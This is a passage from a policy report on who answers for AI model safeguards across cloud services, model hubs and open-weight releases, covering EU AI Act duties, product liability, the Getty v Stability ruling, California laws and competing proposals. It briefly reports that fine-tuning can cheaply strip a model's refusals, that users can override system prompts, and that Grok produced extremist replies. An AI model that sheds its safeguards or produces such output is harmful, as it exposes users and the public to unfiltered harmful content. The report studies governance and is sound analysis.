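Microsoft added R1 to its catalogue in late January 2025, after what it described as red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and security reviews. As usual, Microsoft's content filter ran by default, though customers could opt out. AWS made R1 available at about the same time with no filter on by default, which was also its usual practice, and advised customers to use the model with Bedrock Guardrails.

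In April 2025 Microsoft also released a separate version of R1, called MAI-DS-R1, which it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided, many of them politically sensitive in China, and to produce less harmful output. A customer who chose the original R1 did not get these changes. The following month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing, without giving details, that the company had been able to go inside DeepSeek's model and change it to remove harmful side effects. A customer who heard this could easily have believed that every version of R1 on Microsoft's cloud had been altered.

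Smith also told the senators that Microsoft did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app because of where it stored data and the risk of Chinese propaganda. Hosting R1 on Microsoft's servers resolved the concern about storage, but any slant in the answers came from the weights, so it would have moved to Microsoft's cloud with them.

The main protection documented for customers using Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a filter. In May 2025, the Grok chatbot on the social network X began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Days later, Microsoft announced that it would host Grok 3. The fault would not have affected customers on Microsoft's cloud, because they write their own system prompts. In July the chatbot on X praised Hitler, but Microsoft still added Grok 4 in September.

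Unless the customer had turned it off, Microsoft's standard filter would probably catch open praise of Hitler, but it would be much less likely to catch a politely worded conspiracy theory. A bank that chose Grok for its chatbot would therefore depend on its own tests to catch anything subtler than abuse.

### Which cases become public

In each case, the organisation needed to know in advance which safeguards came with its route. The department had a filter from the first day because it had looked for one before giving students access. Hugging Face learned about the refusals during an attack. A newspaper that used Claude's API, or a company that picked R1 on AWS, could have gone months without noticing that a protection it had heard about was missing.

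These cases are a poor guide to how often each problem occurs, because someone had a reason to publicise each one. Microsoft wanted to sell a filter, and the non-profit wanted to warn voters. Hugging Face had to tell its users about a break-in, but its account also favoured the open models it hosts. Cloud companies announce new models to attract customers.

Published accounts of cloud filters probably over-represent successes. If 100 organisations tried a filter and 40 gave up on it because it blocked too many harmless questions, the vendor could still publish an article about one of the other 60, while few of the 40 would write about their experience. Failures on self-run models are even less likely to become public. For example, a customer who had bought the share fund might be the first outsider to notice that the bank's chatbot had no output check.

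## What law and contracts require of the original developer

EU law requires a model's developer to document the model, follow copyright rules and, for the most advanced models, reduce the risk of large-scale harm. These duties apply on both clouds and hubs, although an open-source release removes some of them. EU law does not generally require the developer to supply the filters that a deployer needs. In England, the High Court found a company not directly liable for versions of a model that a university group had published on the group's own hub pages. Contracts leave deployers responsible for much of the rest but cannot cancel a statutory duty.

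### Who the EU treats as the provider

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. This applies even if the model is free or the provider is based outside the EU. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that develops a model and uploads it to another company's repository is still the provider. Hugging Face therefore doesn't take over OpenAI's duties for gpt-oss-120b by hosting the files.

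A developer also places a model on the market by releasing it through a cloud service or an API, or as a copy on a customer's own machines. Anthropic should therefore count as the provider of Claude on Bedrock, even though AWS operates the model there.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But developers have good reason to follow the guidelines, because the Commission enforces the Act's duties for models and will base its enforcement on them.

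The Act separates models from the systems that companies build with them. A bank that puts a chatbot into service under its own name may be the provider of that system, while the developer remains the provider of the model. For a chatbot about savings accounts, the bank's main duty under the Act would be to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine.

In one situation, the bank could become the provider of the model as well. Suppose a developer supplies a model to the bank's Singapore office and clearly excludes any use in the EU. If the bank then put the model into a chatbot for EU customers, the European Commission would treat the bank as the model's provider, and the bank would have to document training that it did not carry out.

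### Documentation duties and the open-source exemption

These duties apply to general-purpose models. The European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text of the main duties and the open-source exemption. The table also lists the duty of developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, and the extra duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models.

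| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
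| Risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

For the bank, the most useful of these is the documentation for companies that build on the model, which has to give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. A developer that knew its model often let users override the system prompt would probably have to disclose this, and the bank would then know not to rely on the system prompt to stop the model from giving investment advice.

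The exemption removes this duty for many open-source models, whose deployers have to build the most safeguards themselves. These deployers still get some information, because a developer qualifies for the exemption only if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission expects this information to cover the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system. A model card that only warns of possible harmful content, as many of the cards examined by Chae and colleagues do, may not be enough.

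Many open-weight models may not qualify. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission rejects licences that limit use to research, require a separate commercial licence for some uses, or add restrictions once a product has a certain number of users. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably fails this test, because larger companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement.

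Safety restrictions are easier to justify. A developer can forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not discriminate. It can also verify users before they download the model. But if it collects their personal data for any purpose other than the model's security, the Commission treats this as a form of payment. A developer that used the email addresses from a Hugging Face access form for marketing could therefore lose the exemption.

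### Models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can still argue that its model is not among the most capable, but it can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the European Commission regards those as part of the risk reduction that the law requires.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes the text of the extra duties online. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the developer must:

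- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from the model's use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against attack.

These duties last for the model's whole life, but how a developer can meet them depends on how customers access the model. On its own service, a developer can respond to a new jailbreak by adding a classifier. On Bedrock, AWS holds the stored traffic for Anthropic's Fable models, so Anthropic may need AWS to tell it about an incident that Anthropic has to report.

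Once others have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can publish a warning or a corrected version but cannot make anyone act on either. Article 55 does not specify how much more a developer must do before release to make up for this. A regulator could reasonably ask that this extra work include tests of hostile fine-tuning, such as those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

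According to the European Commission, a downstream modifier can become the provider of the changed model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modifier used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

Suppose the bank fine-tunes gpt-oss-120b on 100 million tokens of call-centre transcripts and goes through them three times. A common estimate of the computing required is:

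FLOP = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

With 120 billion parameters and 300 million tokens, this comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is an overestimate because gpt-oss-120b uses only some of its parameters for each token. The bank doesn't need to know how much computing OpenAI used, because a general-purpose model normally takes at least 10²³ FLOP. A third of the original is therefore at least 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 150 times more than the bank used. To reach that minimum, the bank would need about 46 billion tokens, roughly twelve years of its chatbot's traffic at 1,000 questions an hour.

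A specialist AI company could cross the threshold. If the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the threshold would be 3 × 10²⁴, and a company that used 4 × 10²⁴ to train it further would become a provider. That company might also face the duties for systemic risk, because the Commission includes the computing used to produce the original model's weights in the new model's total, which here would be 1.3 × 10²⁵.

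If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate how much computing the original model took, the Commission replaces the threshold with 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ if the original has systemic risk. In the example, a developer that keeps this figure secret could therefore lower the threshold by a factor of 90 for companies that build on its model.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties for the new model.

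The threshold measures computing, which is a poor guide to whether someone has weakened a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes so little computing that it will almost never reach a third of the amount used to train the original. People who do this could still meet the broader test if the change significantly raised the model's systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third mark. On that reading, most people who publish altered models on Hugging Face have none of these duties.

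Some of the responsibility may then stay with the original developer. The Commission set the threshold partly because developers can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change systemic risk, which suggests that it expects them to foresee the effects of smaller ones. A developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk would therefore be unwise to leave small-scale fine-tuning out of its risk assessment.

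It can also be unclear who made a modification. If the bank fine-tunes a model through a cloud service, it chooses the training examples but never holds the weights. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in such cases.

### Help for deployers with high-risk systems

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, including those that assess whether a person is creditworthy. If the bank turned its savings chatbot into a tool for judging loan applications, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and would need detailed knowledge of the underlying model.

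Under Article 25 of the Act, which the EU amended in July 2026, if someone turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, that company must cooperate with the new provider (European Commission, *Article 25*). It has to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. It can avoid all of these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one, so developers have a strong incentive to say this in their terms.

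That exception does not apply to another duty in the same article. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the models have an open-source licence.

OpenAI could therefore owe the bank a written agreement about gpt-oss-120b, even though the bank only downloaded the model. OpenAI could not negotiate with everyone who downloads it, so a standard document published with the weights might be enough, but the article doesn't settle this. On Bedrock, it is also unclear whether the supplier is AWS, which has a contract with the bank, or the developer, which knows how it trained the model. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, which could help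 with both problems.

### A duty to build in safeguards

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has contained a more direct duty to install safeguards, but only against two kinds of output: realistic intimate images of identifiable people generated without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans certain AI systems that generate either kind.

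The ban covers systems intended to produce such material. It also covers other systems if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. The law's introductory text gives examples of suitable measures, including cleaned training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and detection of abuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

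An operator of a hosted image generator can use every measure on that list. For an open-weight image model, compliance may depend on what counts as a significant technical change. If the only safeguard is a separate filter that a user can delete in a minute, a court might find that the developer did too little. Refusal training or cleaned training data would put the developer in a stronger position. Lawmakers also made some allowance for open-source releases by tying the corrective measures expected after someone gets round a safeguard to how the provider released the system. The ban applies to systems, so courts may also have to decide whether a set of weights with no software around it counts as a system.

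### Enforcement and changed dates

The July amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the duties for general-purpose models.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems without safeguards against intimate images and child abuse material |
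| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses such as credit assessment, including the duties to help deployers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

DeepSeek's R1 was already on the market in January 2025, so its developer has until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission does not expect developers of such older models to retrain them if they can't or if the burden would be disproportionate.

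The Commission can now demand information from developers, test their models, and ask them to reduce risks or recall a model from the market. It can fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would work well for a hosted model but would not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office if the developer breaks these rules, so the bank has a remedy if a developer refuses to supply the documentation it owes.

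The amendments also introduced fines for breaching Article 25's duties to cooperate and agree on help. However, for most high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date, the rules will apply only if someone later changes the design significantly. If the bank launched its loan tool in November 2027 and left its design unchanged, it could avoid the new rules for years.

### Compensation for injuries

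The European Commission says its guidelines do not apply to liability. A person injured by an AI product in the EU would rely on national law, including the rules that implement the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, but need not prove carelessness.

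The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses. A pensioner who lost money because the bank's chatbot recommended a share fund would need another basis for a claim, such as financial services law.

Suppose instead that a manufacturer sells a boiler with a built-in assistant, and the assistant tells a householder to disable a safety valve. The householder could claim against the manufacturer for any injury. The model's developer could also be liable as the maker of a defective component, and the householder could then claim the full amount from either company. The developer would have a defence if the defect came from the boiler's design. It might argue, for instance, that the manufacturer left out a filter the developer had recommended in the model card.

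A company can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. The operator of a hosted model clearly controls updates to it. A developer that has published weights has less control, although a court might still expect it to offer a corrected version.

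The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who shares a model on a hub is therefore not liable under it, even if a manufacturer later puts the model into a boiler, though the manufacturer can be. It is less certain whether the exclusion covers a company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid services. It is also unclear whether the new rules apply to developers of older models. If a boiler sold in 2027 contained gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a court would have to decide whether the rules apply to OpenAI.

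### The English ruling on hub pages

The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) is the most detailed court ruling on hub releases. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI over the image model Stable Diffusion. One question was who had released the first versions in August 2022. The files were on the GitHub and Hugging Face pages of CompVis, a German university research group.

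Mrs Justice Joanna Smith concluded that Stability was not directly liable for releasing those versions through the CompVis pages. Getty had a plausible case that Stability was behind the release. Stability had given the researchers access to computing power and announced the launch on its website with links to the CompVis pages, and its chief executive had called the model "our" model in emails. But the judge held that this showed collaboration rather than control. CompVis ran the pages, the licence named two researchers and unnamed contributors as the copyright owners, and Stability's links only directed people to the model.

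A company may still be liable if it has a partner upload its model. Getty had expressly given up any claim that Stability was jointly liable with CompVis, so the judge did not decide that question. Stability also accepted that it had offered the same early versions through its own API, and in one case through its DreamStudio website, and that it was responsible for releasing the later versions in dispute. Stability could therefore face a claim over a model distributed through one channel but not over the same model distributed through another.

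According to the evidence, a Hugging Face engineer raised this problem two weeks before the public release. He asked whether the open model and Stability's own service should have different names, because he feared that someone would use the open model without safeguards to make "horrible things" and that Stability would struggle to explain that its filtered service was different. CompVis advised against using the weights in products without additional safety mechanisms.

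Getty won only a narrow part of its case, about its trade marks appearing in some generated images. Getty said in a statement that the court had refused to hold users responsible for those marks and had held the model provider responsible instead. Getty was a party to the case, but its reading should concern developers who assume that their customers are responsible for every output. According to the law firm CMS, the court gave permission in December 2025 to appeal the copyright claim that Getty lost.

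Getty had also dropped a claim about images that copied its photographs, after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. Blocking prompts works only on a hosted service.

### California's rules for developers and hubs

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model of this size, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law has no exemption for open weights, since it counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment. It doesn't require developers to supply filters for ordinary business use, so it would not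 help the bank stop a model from giving investment advice.

AB 853, which California's governor signed in October 2025, puts a duty on model hubs. It extends a state law that requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to put hidden labels in what their systems produce. Under the text as enacted, from 1 January 2027 a website that offers the weights or source code of these systems for download must not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the labels. Hugging Face, for example, could not keep offering an image model once it knew that the model did not comply. The European Commission, by contrast, puts the duties for an uploaded model on its developer.

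The law that AB 853 extends also requires developers to pass on a safeguard by contract. If a large provider licenses its generator to another company, the licence must require that company to keep the labelling function. If the provider learns that the company has removed it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. If the company had downloaded the weights, revocation would end its legal right to use the model, but its copy would still work.

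### What contracts shift, and what they cannot

AWS makes Bedrock customers responsible for the data they and their users put in, and for the content that comes out. If the bank's chatbot recommended a share fund, AWS could point to this term when the bank tried to recover its losses. AWS also holds customers to the outside developer's use policy, so the bank has to follow Anthropic's rules for Claude even though it pays AWS.

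In June 2026 Microsoft also classed Claude on Foundry as a "Non-Microsoft Product" under its standard terms. Microsoft's promises about its own products, such as its copyright commitment, may therefore not cover Claude, and the bank would need to check Anthropic's terms as well.

Open licences limit the developer's responsibility the most. The Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss provides the model "as is", without warranty, and excludes liability for most kinds of damage. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is similar. A deployer that downloads the model for free usually has no fee to reclaim, and it has no support contract to rely on.

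A disclaimer is an agreement between two parties about which of them bears a loss, so it cannot remove a statutory duty owed to someone else. EU law requires OpenAI to have a copyright policy for gpt-oss-120b whatever the model's licence contains, because the bank cannot waive a duty OpenAI owes to the public. An injured householder never accepted the licence, and the Product Liability Directive forbids companies to exclude their liability to injured people by contract. The Apache licence allows for such rules, since its disclaimers apply "unless required by applicable law".

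The disclaimer can still determine who ultimately pays. If a court ordered a boiler manufacturer to pay a householder €200,000, the manufacturer might try to recover part of it from the model's developer. The licence could defeat that claim, depending on national law. A large deployer might negotiate better terms with a cloud company, but it has nobody to negotiate with when it simply downloads a model.

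In a few places, the AI Act gives legal effect to restrictions a developer places on the use of its model. A clear ban on EU use can make someone else the model's provider, and a clear ban on high-risk use can end the developer's duty to cooperate under Article 25. These bans relieve the developer of duties only because the Act provides for it, so a general disclaimer of liability would not have the same effect.

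In the table, "no" means that no court appears to have ruled on the point by early December 2026.

| Duty | Route | Responsible party | Tested in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: documentation for authorities and deployers | All, but not open-source models without systemic risk | Developer | No |
| EU: copyright policy and training summary | All | Developer; a modifier above one third, for its own changes | No |
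| EU: risk reduction and incident reports for models with systemic risk | All | Developer; a modifier above one third, for the new model | No |
| EU: written agreement to help providers of high-risk systems | All, including open-weight general-purpose models | System provider and model supplier; on clouds, unclear which company is the supplier | No; applies from December 2027 |
| EU: safeguards against intimate images and child abuse material | All, if the product is an AI system | Provider of the system | No |
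| EU: compensation for injury | All, except non-commercial open-source software | Product manufacturer; developer as component maker | No; covers products from after 9 December 2026 |
| UK: direct liability for releasing a model that infringes | Developer's own service | Developer | Stability accepted responsibility for access, so the court did not have to decide it |
| UK: direct liability for releasing a model that infringes | Another organisation's hub page | Not a company that only funded and publicised the model | Yes, but not joint liability |
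| California: safety reports for frontier models | All | Developer | No |
| California: no image, video or audio generators without hidden labels | Download from a hub | Hub | No; applies from January 2027 |
| Contract: responsibility for inputs and outputs | Bedrock | Customer, in its dealings with AWS | No |

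## Arguments about who should answer for safeguards

Most writers on this subject agree that a developer should test its model before release and that a deployer should set up its own product with care. They disagree about who should answer for a safeguard that is lost between release and deployment. Some divide responsibility according to what each party can change. Others would put most of it on the developer or on the hubs and clouds that distribute models, and still others would hold everyone jointly responsible. They weigh the risk of catastrophe against the benefits of open access differently, and they make different assumptions about how deployers behave and how long safeguards last.

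### Each party answers for what it controls

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) argues that the people who controlled the choices behind a harm should answer for it. He founded Drupal, an open-source program for running websites, and wants developers to remain free to publish model weights. He wrote this in July 2026, after Axios reported that US officials had considered measures that could restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

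A model, he points out, does not decide which data it can reach or whether it can act without approval. People make those decisions. With a closed model, the developer usually controls the weights, the access and the updates. Publishing the weights spreads control among several parties:

- The developer controls training, testing, documentation and the decision to release.
- The hub controls what it displays about a model's origin, how it checks files and which access restrictions it offers.
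- The deployer controls which data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what the system logs.
- The user controls deliberate misuse.

On this view, the bank would answer for a chatbot that recommended a share fund, because the bank chose to launch it without an output check. OpenAI would answer for the quality of its tests on gpt-oss-120b and for what it told deployers about the results.

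Buytaert compares this with Drupal, where someone who runs a fraudulent website is responsible for the fraud and the Drupal project is responsible for handling security flaws. The project keeps flaws private until it can publish a fix and tell site owners to upgrade. The comparison fits the bank, which wants its safeguards to work and would install a fix. It fits less well when someone deliberately removes a model's refusals, because they will ignore any corrected version.

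The main objection, which follows from that difference, is that a developer can foresee that some people will strip out its safeguards, and it is the only party that can test or change the model before anyone else has a copy. Buytaert accepts that release is effectively irreversible and calls this the strongest argument for restricting it. He would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached this point, though he thought one eventually would.

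The second condition could be very hard to meet. If five developers in different countries were about to publish similar models, blocking any one would achieve little. A government therefore could not justify blocking any of them, even if blocking all five would prevent real harm. Buytaert's definition of catastrophe also excludes fraud and ordinary abuse, which he would leave to rules for products and users.

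### The developer answers first

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also start from the fact that a release cannot be reversed, but they reach a stricter conclusion. Copies of a released model spread quickly, and removing its safeguards takes little skill or money. Nobody downstream can restore the safeguards to those copies, so the decision to release matters most, yet each developer makes it alone.

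Their example is gpt-oss, which OpenAI delayed for more safety testing and then released after judging it safe enough by its own standard. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

Özcan and her co-authors want shared standards that become stricter as models become more capable. Developers of the most advanced models might have to release the weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Partnership on AI makes a related proposal for models with unusual new abilities. Developers would offer these models through an API first, watch for unexpected harm, and publish the weights later if the safeguards prove adequate.

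The low cost of removing safeguards supports this position. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, cites a finding that someone could remove the refusals from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. According to NTIA, the precautions a company can take when customers fine-tune a model on its servers do not work reliably once the weights are public.

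Restricting release also has drawbacks. NTIA notes that open weights let outsiders check a developer's safety claims and let organisations process sensitive data without sending it to another company. It adds that deployers can build safeguards that a general-purpose developer might not think of. For example, the maker of an online therapy chatbot can add filters for harmful mental health advice. Buytaert argues that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy might protect those laboratories from competition without making anyone safer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly warns that, under central control of computing power, established AI companies could capture the regulator, and academic and open-source research could suffer.

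Özcan and colleagues accept that openness has these benefits, but argue that one serious misuse could turn the public against open models, so standards would help preserve openness. A tiered system could also leave most models unrestricted. The bank could still download a model that answers questions about savings accounts, while a model that greatly helped people make biological weapons would face conditions.

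Limiting a model to verified users may not stop it from spreading, however. Meta first limited its LLaMA model to researchers, but people soon put it on the file-sharing network BitTorrent (Gorwa and Veale, 2024, *Moderating model marketplaces*). For a really dangerous model, verified users would probably need access through a hosted service, which would allow less inspection and local control than open weights do. The essay also does not specify how capable a model must be before the stricter conditions apply.

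### Hubs as a point of control

A regulator that cannot reach every developer or deployer might turn to the sites where models are shared. Gorwa and Veale call such a site a potential "regulatory access point". They studied moderation at Hugging Face, the software site GitHub and the image-model site Civitai, and found that all three had largely improvised their approach.

In 2022, a researcher trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan. His chatbot posted there over 30,000 times, and he uploaded the model to Hugging Face, which had no policy for such a case. The company's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online but adding more warnings and removing the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. Staff later blocked access completely because they could not find a licence or access form that would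 ensure people used the model only for research.

A year later, Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. It cited the licence of an underlying project, which prohibited "religious and political activities". Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether official pressure was behind the request. They object that the hub used a vague licence term to remove what many countries would treat as legitimate satire. GitHub had received similar requests from China in 2021, but many of the projects remained available in Europe.

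In 2019 GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that generated fake nude pictures of women, but several copies were online in 2023. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees and at first did almost no moderation. By late 2023 it had banned sexual images of real people and promised human review of images made with models of real people. But the review depended on uploaders labelling their models honestly, which people making abusive images had good reason not to do.

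Models are harder to judge than posts because a moderator cannot tell what a model will produce by reading its weights. A model may reproduce parts of its training data, or combine scattered facts about a person into a profile that appears nowhere in that data. It is also a tool, so a moderator has to choose whether to judge what the uploader intended, what people have done with the model or what they could do with it. Intentions are the easiest to check because uploaders describe them, but uploaders can lie. Finding actual misuse requires monitoring how people use the model outside the hub, and assessing possible misuse can require scientific tests.

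Under EU law, a platform can become liable if it fails to act after learning of clearly illegal content, but it does not have to investigate every upload in detail. A complaint about what a model could do may require such an investigation. Gorwa and Veale therefore propose "evidence packs", standard forms that specify what a complainant must supply. A useful pack might contain the prompts, the resulting images and proof that people had used the model to harm someone. Gorwa and Veale also want hubs to enforce only licences from an approved list.

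Hugging Face had about 300,000 models in August 2023 and almost nine times as many by February 2026, so individual review has become less practical. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes the change to new laws and pressure from payment companies. Tensor.Art, a similar site, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies thus brought about restrictions that complaints and critical press coverage had not, although they answer to no regulator for decisions about AI models.

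The ban also moved part of the problem to Hugging Face, where users uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models they had saved, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The move may still have deterred casual misusers, because Civitai had displayed sample pictures beside each model, which users found much easier than browsing Hugging Face. But a rule would do more if it applied to every hub.

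### Clouds as intermediaries for regulators

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, make a similar case for companies that rent out computing power. Regulators often depend on what AI developers report about themselves, and a cloud company could check those reports. It could also protect model weights from theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify customers' identities and activities, and cut off those who broke the rules. Banks already do comparable work under anti-money-laundering laws.

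The proposal concerns the few customers who train or run the most advanced models on rented machines. It leaves out ready-made model services such as Bedrock, though Heim and colleagues say the same roles could help if governments wanted to regulate those too. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) extends the argument to everyday use of models, because the companies that rent out machines for training also process requests to models. AWS already stores and reviews customers' traffic to Fable, but it does this to meet Anthropic's conditions, not a regulator's.

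The extension makes the privacy objection more serious. Heim and colleagues answer it by pointing out that their scheme covers a few large companies and can rely mostly on billing records and basic technical data. A pensioner's question about her savings reveals far more about an individual than a record of how many processors a laboratory rented, and Ansari acknowledges that monitoring individual requests affects privacy more directly than monitoring training runs.

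*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests a compromise in which software would keep and inspect particular logs only after a highly precise classifier found signs of a specific misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Such precision is hard to achieve when misuse is rare, because most of the requests that even a good classifier flags may be harmless. The paper also notes that critics have called identity checks by cloud companies incompatible with privacy rules.

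The other objection to regulating through cloud providers is that it would reduce competition. AWS, Microsoft and Google control two-thirds of the global cloud computing market, according to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026). A regulator could therefore reach much of the market through three companies, but this would also give them more power over their customers and rivals. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because their rules would cover only very large workloads. That reasoning would not apply to a scheme that covered every customer of a model service.

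Cloud companies also have financial ties to the developers they would supervise, as Amazon does to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have a strong incentive to collude on false reports, and recommend outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. Amazon did not protect Anthropic in June 2026, when a report by Amazon researchers led to the withdrawal of Fable 5. But Amazon was not acting as a regulator's inspector then, and a single case is weak evidence of how it would behave in that role.

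Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of models, and judged that major providers already used the basic technology for 15 of them commercially. He made the ratings himself, and a second rater who checked seven agreed exactly on five. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. Fine-tuning could remove controls inside a model but leave those on the surrounding platform in place. This supports regulating cloud platforms, but only for models that run on them.

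### Sharing the work

Partnership on AI tries to avoid relying on any single party. Its document on open models lists 15 measures and names the parties that should lead or support each one. The table shows seven of the measures, using this report's terms for the document's categories.

| Measure | Who leads | Who supports |
|---|---|---|
| Filter training data | Developer | Downstream modifier |
| Test for misuse | Developer | Downstream modifier, deployer |
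| Moderate hosted models | Hub | None named |
| Add safeguards for a particular use | Downstream modifier, deployer | None named |
| Watch for misuse after release | Developer, deployer | Downstream modifier, hub |
| Receive reports of incidents | Developer, hub, deployer | Downstream modifier |
| Penalise breaches of policy | Hub, deployer | None named |

The document describes safety as a shared task, but it gives the most responsibility to the developer, who leads, alone or with others, on 12 of the 15 measures.

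Chae and colleagues propose to connect the documents that pass between these parties. A "safety card" would describe which other models influenced a model, how its developer trained its safety behaviour and how it failed under realistic misuse. A standard use policy would state what people may not do with the model. A revised Apache licence would include that policy to give it legal force.

The last step matters because the ordinary Apache licence grants broad rights without requiring users to agree to anything, so a separate use policy on the developer's website may not bind them. US courts have often been sceptical of terms that a site merely links to. Even a binding policy can be hard to enforce, and Chae and colleagues accept that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect breaches. They suggest making users acknowledge the terms before downloading, encouraging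 the community to report misuse, and having hubs remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These measures might work against an abusive image model on a public page, but they would not reveal that a bank's chatbot has no output check.

The Xi Jinping case shows that hubs relying on licences also risk having to interpret terms that someone else wrote badly. Standard terms would help, and Partnership on AI also suggests that hubs list the licences they are prepared to enforce.

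A more basic objection is that when several parties share a duty, each may leave it to the others. Partnership on AI itself warns of responsibility "falling through the cracks". Suppose a software company fine-tunes an open-weight model, builds it into a customer-service program and sells the program to the bank. The model's developer has recommended an output filter in the model card. The software company assumes that the bank will add one to suit its own rules, and the bank assumes that a finished product already has one. Both assumptions are reasonable, but nobody adds the filter and the bank's customers get unfiltered advice.

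Partnership on AI's own list has this weakness. All five of its measures for detecting and responding to harm have at least two leaders, whereas eight of its ten measures for preventing harm have only one. Partnership on AI mainly recommends better communication between the parties. A contract that names one party for each task, and another to take over if the first fails, would be firmer. The bank could demand such a contract from the software company, but not from a developer whose model it had simply downloaded.

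### The facts behind the disagreement

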